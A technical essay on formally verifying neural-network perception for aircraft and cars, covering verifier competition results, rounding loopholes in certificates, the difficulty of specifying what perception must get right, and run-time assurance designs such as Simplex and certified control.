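With a small α, the network stays more accurate, but intervals alone no longer prove its robustness, so a verifier has to complete the proof by branch and bound. Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks this way for the 2026 competition and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. The table shows four of the networks.

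| Dataset, budget (maximum change) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Provably correct within the budget | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, wider network | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, the provably trained network misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered images, while the best adversarially trained network, which comes without a proof, misclassifies about one in sixteen. Faster verifiers would barely help, because only 1.3% of the images remained undecided.

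At 2/255, the proved scores partly reflect the limits of the verifier. The wider network is the more accurate of the two but has the lower proved score, and α,β-CROWN could not decide 14.3% of its images. If all of those images are in fact robust, the network's true score is about 75%. Across the six networks, 2,994 cases were left undecided, which at 1,000 seconds each amounts to almost 35 days of computing.

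### Limiting how fast the output can change

A different design makes the proof almost free. A network F has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Suppose the top class leads the runner-up by a margin M. Under the Euclidean measure, Brau and colleagues explain, the prediction cannot change within a radius of

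M/(L√2).

The √2 accounts for an attacker who lowers one score and raises the other at once. A single run of the network gives M, so the robustness certificate takes no more computation than the prediction. Randomized smoothing needs thousands of runs, and branch and bound may take minutes.

Nearly every standard network has some Lipschitz constant, but the bounds that are easy to compute are far too large to be useful. The usual bound multiplies the layers' constants. In the small network above, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2. Adding two numbers can stretch distances by another √2. The product is 2, although y never changes faster than x does. Since y is 0 at x = 0, this bound gives y ≤ 2, which is no better than the intervals gave.

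Designers therefore build each layer to have a constant of 1, using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the data without stretching it. However, Brau and colleagues mention that a plain stack of ReLU layers under this kind of constraint cannot represent the absolute value, the function that the small network computes, without flattening its slope. *LipNeXt* uses the absolute value as the nonlinear function for some of its units. One such unit can replace the whole small network, with a constant of 1 and the correct bound of 1.

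A large margin alone is not evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary network, ResNet-56, with a Lipschitz-bounded one on a single CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 between its top two class scores, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 reduced that margin to zero. The Lipschitz-bounded network was guaranteed to keep its classification under any perturbation smaller than about 0.24.

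The best deterministic results on ImageNet come from *LipNeXt*, which has two billion weights. One version classified 57.0% of unaltered photographs correctly and was provably right on 41.2% under any change within a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Another version, trained for a radius of 1, classified 41.0% correctly and was provably right on 22.4% at that radius. The best ordinary networks classify 91% of unaltered photographs correctly, and randomized smoothing has reached 64% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.

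A radius of 36/255 is also very small. Within it, an attacker can change one pixel value by 36 brightness steps, or every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by less than a tenth of a step.

Doubling the network from one to two billion weights raised the two certified scores by only 0.9 and 1.3 points. BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million weights, had already reached 40.7% at the smaller radius, helped by computer-generated training images, which *LipNeXt* did not use on ImageNet. More data would probably help too. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. If gains on ImageNet are similar, reaching the accuracy of ordinary networks would take many doublings.

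### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Provably trained and Lipschitz-bounded networks are special designs. The best evidence of what verifiers can do with a wider range of networks comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition held since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost.

In 2026 α,β-CROWN came first, as it had the year before, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote Vibecheck over two months for two researchers at Stony Brook University, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 79% and 78%. The leading tools all use linear bounds and branch and bound, and they run on graphics processors. A deliberately basic entry, SuperSimple, tried an attack and then linear bounds without splitting, and settled 46%.

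The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because almost a third of the cases involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
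| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights doesn't determine the difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier and the largest network in the competition. These properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image, but the competition report does not say how large the changes can be. When the permitted changes are small enough, nearly every unit is stable and even a huge network behaves almost like a single linear function. Other networks with tens of millions of weights were easy to verify because they have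 only two to five inputs, so a verifier can split the input range directly.

The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGG-16, but 77 of their 200 properties remained unsettled at a budget of 1/255. Transformers contain operations that bend the output much more than a ReLU does, so simple linear bounds fit them poorly. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed this benchmark and the ones for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and excluded from all three the cases that basic bounds could settle. The unsettled share is therefore higher than it would be for randomly chosen photographs.

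The traffic-sign classifiers come closest to a component that a car maker might submit. Two of the three networks classify more than 95% of German signs correctly, but no tool proved any property of any of the three, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 cases. These networks are unusual in storing most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory, so the result may not carry over to other sign classifiers.

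The size of the input set matters just as much in a benchmark on indoor scenes, where the network has to recognise an object while the camera shifts or turns very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to 6. Even movements that small changed some answers, and a real robot's camera moves much farther between two images.

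Progress from one year to the next is hard to measure. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 cases in that year's main track. It settled 589 more in 2026, but this is weak evidence that the tool improved, because the track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. Both years' reports list benchmarks for tracking progress between years as an idea for the future. The clearest change is that an AI-written verifier, which did not exist in 2025, finished ahead of every established tool but one in 2026.

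### How these networks compare with ones in use

Few manufacturers publish the size of the networks in their vehicles, so the comparison here is with standard designs. ResNet50 has about 26 million weights. The basic version of the vision transformer has about 86 million, more than a thousand times as many as the transformers in the competition. The competition also includes a version of YOLO, a popular object detector, but its proposers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and reduced the images to 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties set for this reduced version.

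*LipNeXt*, however, is larger than any of these standard designs. Levy and Perl's objection that proofs cannot handle networks of modern size is out of date if size means the number of weights, but it still holds for the networks that engineers choose for their accuracy. A supplier can get a proof for a very large network by designing the network around the proof, but such a network currently gets 43% of unaltered ImageNet photographs wrong. Many recent perception systems also use transformers, whose central operation, attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees at radii comparable to those of other designs.

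An authority might accept a less accurate network for a simpler task. Telling a runway from a taxiway is easier than sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, and the loss of accuracy could be much smaller. Neither the competition nor the work on ImageNet shows whether it would be.

### Wrong answers

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs that can make their answers wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. On the sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 right answers and 86 wrong ones, for a score of −3,270. Across the whole main track, NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, nnenum gave 58, α,β-CROWN gave one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none. Agate gave 955 because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples.

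The totals combine false counterexamples and false proofs, which have very different consequences. An engineer can check a doubtful counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof may go unnoticed until an accident. The competition detects a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or the organisers know the right answer beforehand. To make detection more likely, one benchmark contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks seldom find. α,β-CROWN made its one error on this benchmark.

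On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. These proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most of the cases with adversarial examples, so a program that always answered "proved" would also have received full marks. ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but satisfied it on another, because the two machines rounded differently. They therefore scored the competition twice. When they accepted violations that were off by up to 10⁻⁶, more counterexamples became valid and contradicted more supposed proofs. The number of incorrect results rose from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for NNV, and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, which samples a network's outputs instead of bounding them.

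A tolerance can also make a counterexample count against a property that has been correctly proved. In the small example, y ≤ 1 for every x between −1 and 1, but if an input may exceed its limit by 10⁻⁶, x = 1.000001 counts as a counterexample. Since 2026 the organisers have required the input to lie strictly within the set. If the output breaks the property only because they allow an error of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof.

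### Exact proofs and inexact hardware

Rounding can also make a proof fail in practice, even if its reasoning is correct. Most proofs treat the weights and inputs as exact numbers, but a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven, and near 100 million it can represent only multiples of 8.

Suppose a supplier adds one more term to the small network:

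(ReLU(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸) − x.

In exact arithmetic this extra term is always zero, so y is still at most 1 and the proof that y ≤ 1.5 is still correct. In 32-bit arithmetic, x + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸ for every x between −1 and 1, so the term equals −x and the network outputs 2 at x = −1.

Training is unlikely to produce such weights by accident, but a dishonest supplier could insert them. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to Lipschitz certificates issued by a formally verified program that computes exactly, even though such certificates are usually very cautious. Someone who controls the weights could make that program issue false certificates for ordinary test images at standard budgets. An authority that receives both the network and its certificates from the same supplier should take this possibility seriously.

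Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and separately bounds how far the rounded scores can stray from the ideal ones anywhere within the radius. It also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. In outline, if rounding can move each score by at most δ, the ideal margin M has to satisfy

M > √2 · L · ε + 2δ

instead of M > √2 · L · ε. According to Murray, this is the first method of its kind that is both efficient and sound for the network as a computer really runs it.

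The software that calculates L can also introduce errors. Many programs estimate a layer's constant with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. If a program stops too early, L comes out too small and the guaranteed radius too large. For example, an estimate of 0.8 for a true value of 1 turns a radius of 0.24 into 0.30. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the published code of one well-known method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of handwritten test digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on more than 98.42% of the digits. Methods that approach the constant from above avoid underestimating it.

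*LipNeXt* trains in a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits, and it approximates the matrix calculations that keep its layers from stretching distances. It corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. Brau and colleagues point out that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process, so the 41.2% on ImageNet is a guarantee about an idealised network.

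### Proofs that a second program can check

An authority need not trust a large verifier if the verifier outputs a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the small network, the proof would consist of the inequalities ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2 and the instruction to add them. The checker would confirm, using exact fractions, that both inequalities follow from the range of x and that x cancels in the sum, leaving 1, which is less than 1.5. For branch and bound, the proof is a tree of cases with a calculation like this at the end of each branch, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

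Isac and colleagues added this ability to a neural-network verifier in 2022, and several groups have continued the work. The competition does not yet require it, and Ladner and colleagues call it a longer-term goal. One obvious obstacle is that the record grows with the number of cases. PyRAT guards against rounding errors in its calculations without producing such a record, but its developers promise this only for ordinary processors, not for the graphics processors that make the leading tools fast.

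A checked record removes most doubts about the verifier, but not about the hardware. The small network with the extra term would pass an exact check and still output 2. The proof has to cover the number format and order of operations on the flight computer, or engineers have to bound the difference separately, as Murray does. Changing the processor or compiler after approval could require engineers to redo this analysis, even if every weight stays the same.

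## Can anyone state formally what perception must get right?

Before a verifier can prove a property, someone has to state it mathematically. For ACAS Xu, a few inequalities were enough. For example, the rule about an aircraft directly ahead applies whenever the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the first, with both above a stated speed. Each condition is a range for one of the network's five inputs.

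When the input is a camera image instead of the five numbers, the rule "if there is a pedestrian in the road, report one" needs a formula over 150,528 pixel values that is true of every image with a pedestrian in the road and false of every other image. Nobody has written one. Such a formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car could use it instead of the network. Engineers train networks for this task because they can't write the rule. Faster verifiers can't supply the missing formula, so its absence is a more serious objection to formal guarantees than the size of modern networks.

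Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers a complete specification infeasible for all but the most trivial learned tasks. Even the English sentence about the pedestrian is unfinished. Engineers still have to decide which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden the network must detect one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Burton writes the finished requirement as a contract:

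for every input i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)),

where A is a set of assumptions about the operating conditions, M(i) is the system's output and G is what that output must satisfy. Writing G down is useful even if nobody proves anything, because it forces these decisions into the open. But G depends on the image as well as the output, since "no pedestrian" is right for some images and wrong for others. Burton concludes that engineers cannot in practice prove the contract for all inputs and have to infer it from evidence. The proposed substitute is a minimum probability that G holds over the inputs the system will meet, and Burton admits that nobody can fully describe that distribution for a system as complex as a self-driving car.

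A requirement on perception can be stated precisely when the network reports physical quantities. Valentin's runway network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and yaw, so one could require the estimated offset to be within one metre of the true offset. But the true offset is not among the network's inputs, and a verifier could only get it from the image by using another perception system.

Some requirements are impossible to meet because the image does not contain the answer. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) prove that, for AI systems that act on observations, a check can accept exactly the right cases only if any two situations that look the same to it call for the same decision. If fog makes an empty road and a road with a pedestrian look identical, no detector can be right about both. The specification must then exclude such images or require the car to brake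 for all of them, and either way someone must define which images they are.

### What a certificate around a photograph covers

Verification researchers usually work around the lack of a formula for what an image shows by proving robustness around a photograph that a person has labelled. The person decides what the photograph shows, and the verifier only has to check that the network gives the same label to every image within a set distance of it. Ladner and colleagues use a task of this kind as their example of a verification problem.

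Images seen in service have no labels, so a certificate shows that the network's answer is stable but not that it is correct. A network that answered "no pedestrian" to every image would be certified on all of them, at any radius.

With labelled images the guarantee includes correctness, but it covers only those images and their neighbourhoods. Suppose a supplier has 10,000 test images and proves that the network is right throughout the neighbourhoods of 9,500 of them. The images a car takes tomorrow will practically never lie within a few brightness steps of a test image, so the supplier can only infer from the sample how many of them would also get certificates. If the test images are independent draws from the images the car will meet, at least about 94.6% of future images would get one, with 95% confidence. At ten images a second, the car could therefore meet an image without a guarantee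 about every two seconds.

The network will probably be right about most of those images, though the proofs don't show it. Even if all 10,000 test images had certificates, the 3/n bound would still allow one uncertified image every five and a half minutes. The 95% measures something stronger than test accuracy, but like any statistic, it applies only to the distribution the images came from.

Pixel budgets also exclude most of the image changes a camera encounters. Rotating a 224-by-224 image by one degree moves points near the edge by about two pixels. Where black meets white, some values change by the full 255 brightness steps, while the budgets in proofs about photographs are typically 8 steps or fewer. A sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels can change 1,200 values from one extreme to the other, a Euclidean distance of about 35 when values are scaled from 0 to 1. Similarly, Kwiatkowska and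 Zhang describe a study in which language models trained to withstand single-word replacements still failed when the researchers manipulated syntax or meaning.

### Networks that ignore changes that matter

A larger budget would cover more of these changes, but it would also cover images whose right answer is different. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They looked for the reverse of an adversarial example, a small edit that makes people change their answer while the network keeps its old one.

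Their program took an image of a digit and searched the data for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then moved the first image towards the second within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled the results. With a maximum change of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the automatic edits changed people's answer for 37% of the digits and the manual edits for 88%.

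Tramèr and colleagues tested these images on a network by Zhang and colleagues, which came with a proof that no change of up to 0.4 could make it mislabel 87% of the test digits. On the 100 automatically edited digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but the label people chose only 63% of the time. On the 50 manually edited digits, it gave the label people chose 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. Tramèr and colleagues stress that the proof is mathematically correct. The fault lies in the specification, which required the network to keep the original label even when an edit had changed the digit, for example from a 3 to a 5.

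An undefended network did better. Within a budget of 0.3, it agreed with people on 33% of the digits whose meaning had changed, while a network adversarially trained for that budget agreed on none. The sample was small, since only about a fifth of the automatic edits at 0.3 had changed people's answer. But across a series of networks trained against different budgets, agreement with people on such images fell as the budget grew. Training on rotated and shifted digits as well brought the networks closer to human judgement, though those trained for large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

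This happens because pixel distance does not match what people see. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change to a given image that alters the true answer. If the distance measure does not match human judgement, some harmless change may be larger than ε*. A budget below ε* then allows the network to fail on that harmless change, while a budget above ε* requires it to ignore a change that alters the true answer. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of Euclidean length 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible.

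They also prove that nobody can expect to find a perfect measure, one under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another. With such a measure, one could classify a new image without error by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Building the measure is therefore as hard as solving the whole task, and the pedestrian formula was circular in the same way.

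This conflict matters less for today's proofs about photographs than for those about digits, because 0.4 is more than 100 brightness steps and few photographic proofs go beyond 8. But Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that attacks within 8 steps spoiled about one in ten of the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict in any set of images with small objects. Suppose a distant pedestrian fills 5 by 12 pixels and differs from the road behind by 0.2 in each of the 180 color values. Painting the pedestrian out is a change of length 0.2 × √180, or about 2.7. Randomized smoothing already gives some ImageNet photographs a certified radius of 3. A certificate of that size around this image would prove that the network gives the same answer whether or not the pedestrian is there.

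### Specifying the scene instead of the pixels

Defenders of formal methods can reply that nobody needs a complete specification. An engineer can describe particular changes to the input by their physical cause and prove that the network handles those changes correctly. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call for guarantees of this kind, covering object movement and lighting, and list them among the field's open problems.

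The simplest case is dimming, which multiplies every value of a photograph x by the same number a, between 0.8 and 1. Each unit in the first layer computes a(w·x) + b, which is linear in a. The network effectively has one input instead of 150,528, and a verifier can split that input's range as it would for ACAS Xu. White pixels may darken by 51 steps, far more than per-pixel proofs allow, but the set of dimmed images excludes the meaningless combinations of pixel changes that make those proofs difficult. A rotation likewise needs only one number, the angle. The competition benchmark with camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre belongs to this family, and movements this small show how hard the realistic versions are to verify.

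These specifications still start from labelled photographs, so generalizing from them to future images remains statistical. They are also only as good as their account of the physical change. When the sun goes behind a cloud, shadows fade and reflections disappear, which no single factor a can reproduce. If the camera moves sideways, it captures things the original photograph did not show, so a proof needs a three-dimensional model of the scene.

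The limits can also be based on human performance. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu, Marsso and colleagues propose that a change to an image which does not affect people's decisions should not affect the network's either. They tested about 2,000 participants to measure how much people could tolerate of eight kinds of image change, and turned the results into requirements that a program can check. This avoids defining "pedestrian" and ties the limits to human vision, as Tramèr and colleagues' results suggest one should. But the limits come from averages over particular people and pictures, and the check is itself a test on sampled images.

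The most ambitious answer is to replace the photographs with a model that generates them. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Their method has four steps.

1. Engineers train a generator g that turns the aircraft's position and heading s, plus a few numbers z for everything else that varies, into a plausible image.
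2. They connect its output to the controller f, which gives a combined network f(g(s, z)) with only a few inputs.
3. A verifier bounds the steering command for every s and z in a stated range.
4. A model of how the aircraft moves turns those bounds into a claim about where it can go.

They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre. The specification concerns metres and degrees, as in ACAS Xu, although the controller takes only pixels as input. The tools for stating such properties have since improved. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's old specification language could not express a property involving several runs of the same network, but the version released in 2026 can, and it also allows several networks in one property.

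The guarantee holds only for the images that g can produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore also measured statistically how well the generator covers real images. Even if the proved set contained all of 3,000 new runway photographs, the 3/n bound would still allow up to 1 in 1,000 future ones to fall outside it. Engineers must also check that g produces the right image for each s. If it produces the view from three metres off the centre line when s is two metres, the proof concerns the wrong position. The method does rule out every hidden failure within the generated set, which no amount of testing could do.

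Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2022), in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, would start from the behaviour of the whole system. The requirement "The car keeps a minimum distance from obstacles" concerns physical quantities, and engineers can derive from it what perception has to deliver. They might find that missing a pedestrian matters at 20 metres but not yet at 200. This makes the requirement on the network much clearer, but someone still has to relate the images to the distances.

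### Guaranteed Safe AI and the physical world

Dalrymple and colleagues extend the same idea far beyond perception in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation. The world model has to include all the future effects that matter to the specification, but it can omit others. Where feasible, it should err on the side of caution.

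Andrew Dickson attacked this programme in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology, or detailed enough measurements to start a model from. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this guaranteed only that the program was free of bugs, not that the landing would succeed or even that the computer would not short-circuit. Roughly half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the failure risk to programming failures. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%. Despite the great deal of money and talent that has gone into self-driving cars, none comes with a proof that it will not crash.

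A reader replied on the Alignment Forum, where the essay appeared, that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. Dickson objects, for example, that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating entire human bodies for years, whereas the reader takes the proposal to concern narrower questions, such as whether a synthesis machine can produce certain known pathogens. The criticism is fair on that point. Dickson also treats estimates and guarantees as opposites, but Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows a guarantee to be a bound on a probability.

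That bound does not remove the main difficulty. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of a violation is at most p as long as the world behaves as the model allows, and suppose the world departs from the model with probability q. Then

P(violation) ≤ p + q.

If p is one in a billion and q is one in a thousand, the total is still about one in a thousand. Better proofs reduce only p. To estimate q, engineers have to compare the model with the world, and the 3/n bound limits what they can learn from that.

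A cautious model can make q small with acceptable drawbacks in some areas. A planner need not predict where a pedestrian will walk if the model allows any direction at any speed a person could reach. Caution has much greater drawbacks for images. A set broad enough to contain every possible picture of a pedestrian would also contain many pictures of postboxes and shadows, and a network that had to report a pedestrian for all of them would raise so many false alarms that the car would brake constantly.

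Dickson therefore seems right that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach in the near term for a camera in open traffic. The conclusion is less convincing for a restricted setting such as one runway in clear weather, where engineers can measure how often the model fails. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) is milder than its title suggests. It favours formal verification as one approach among several but criticises many papers for claiming too much for it.

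### Proofs of software have become much cheaper

Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would help much in time, though they already have for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to require years of expert effort.

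The properties were simple to state. The proofs establish that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that software produced the specifications by converting existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs, into formal statements about all inputs. The proofs are about 180 million lines long, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

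A supplier could use the same methods to prove that the program running a pedestrian detector never crashes, whatever image it receives. That proof would be useful, but the detector could still miss every pedestrian. "Does not read outside its allotted memory" means the same thing for an image decoder and a music player, and the processor's rules determine whether it is true. No such rules determine whether an image "shows a pedestrian", so a fuzz test of a detector can be turned into a formal statement about crashes but not about whether the detector recognizes people.

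More elaborate properties require more human judgement. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove that the code behind the Signal messaging protocol has key security properties, such as authentication. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a small program checked. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. An agent helped write the specifications under human guidance. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, observe in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Wayne (2026), who teaches formal methods, likewise points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that verifying a property requires having a property to verify.

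AI will probably also reduce the work of proving things about networks, as the success of the AI-written verifier Vibecheck suggests. Suppliers could then produce certificates for more images, larger ranges of lighting and more detailed scene models. An AI system could even write the scene model. But while a reviewer can read and dispute 26,000 lines of definitions, a learned scene generator may have millions of weights that nobody can read. Engineers would have to test the generator against real photographs before relying on any proof that uses it, and decide how many photographs are enough.

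## Can a system be shown safe when its perception cannot?

An authority approves a whole aircraft or car, which can be safe even if one of its parts sometimes fails. Engineers who cannot prove that a perception network is right about every image can therefore try to prove that its mistakes will not cause an accident. This proof is about the brakes, the steering and a small amount of ordinary code.

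### A simple controller held in reserve

The best-known arrangement of this kind is called Simplex. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 proposal by Seto and colleagues.

1. Engineers define the unsafe states, such as a car touching an obstacle.
2. They build a simple fallback controller by conservative methods and work out from which states it can always keep the vehicle safe. These states are the recovery region.
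3. A complex controller, which may contain neural networks, drives while the vehicle is inside that region.
4. A run-time monitor, a simpler component that checks the system during operation, switches to the fallback when the vehicle reaches the region's edge.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, and its fallback takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5), or 50 metres, to stop. If the monitor switches to the fallback while a stationary obstacle is at least 50 metres away, the car stops in time, whatever the complex controller had commanded. The proof does not use the network's weights, so the supplier can keep them secret, and retraining the network does not invalidate the proof.

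The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, according to *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021). Its main controller is complex, and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out this approach for aviation under the name run-time assurance. It was written with unmanned aircraft in mind but states that it may suit some aspects of manned ones. It lets an applicant use a function whose source code is unavailable, and it is meant to keep changes to the approval small when the applicant later upgrades that function.

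Two of the approach's requirements, as Nagarajan and colleagues explain them, limit where it can work. The monitor, the switch and the fallback must meet the assurance level that the complex function would have needed, so if a failure of that function would be catastrophic, all three need level A. Also, wherever the complex function operates, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a fallback must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the applicant must build it or give up operating there.

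### A network that follows the centreline

*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a trial of the standard's first edition. A network estimated an aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline from camera images, and a controller steered by that estimate. Three monitors estimated the same position without machine learning. One used GPS, one looked for the painted line with conventional edge detection, and one added up measured accelerations. A selector chose the most reliable estimate, and a contingency manager ordered the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often. Engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof of correctness.

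They then deliberately used a badly trained network, one trained only on morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe, and did so again when a network trained on afternoon images ran at noon. Cofer does not report the number of runs, so the trial shows that the design can work but not how reliably. The test was also favourable, because afternoon light does not affect GPS.

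Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. This seems plausible on a runway, because surveyors can measure the centreline and GPS can locate the aircraft. It seems harder for pedestrians, whose positions aren't on any map.

### The monitor has to see too

In the braking example, the monitor needs the distance to the obstacle. If it gets this distance from the network and the network misses the obstacle, the monitor will not trigger the brakes. Jackson and colleagues point out that standard Simplex designs have this gap, because they provide a backup for the controller but assume that perception is correct.

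A monitor could have its own, simpler perception. Jackson and colleagues argue that it would have to be verifiable, tolerant (intervening only when necessary), and sensitive enough to prevent accidents in a wide range of ordinary conditions, and that these requirements conflict in a car. Their example is a monitor that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, in falling snow. If the monitor brakes when 10% of the pulses return from nearby, snow will stop the car on an empty road. If it waits for 90%, it will miss a motorcycle. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles would solve this, but would probably be too complex to verify.

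In certified control, the complex main controller must give a monitor evidence, selected from sensor readings, that each action is safe before taking it. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller cannot invent any. For the action "continue straight ahead", the monitor makes three checks.

1. Every selected lidar point lies beyond the car's stopping distance.
2. The points extend across the whole width and height of the lane.
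3. No gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set size.

A laser pulse that returns from beyond the stopping distance shows that nothing blocked its path. If such pulses are spaced closely enough, no obstacle both wider and taller than the gaps between them can be within the stopping distance. The controller may use any method to discard snowflakes. If it wrongly discards the points on a real obstacle, it leaves a gap in the evidence and the monitor refuses permission.

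Jackson and colleagues built a certified control system for a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor let the car continue through the confetti but blocked it when they made the controller discard the cables. The monitor had 32 lines of code, which they proved correct by hand, compared with 2,162 lines for the controller's part. All but 98 of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, so the ratio of nearly 70 to 1 is a poor measure of how hard the task was. Certified control still helps, because without it someone would have to verify the libraries too.

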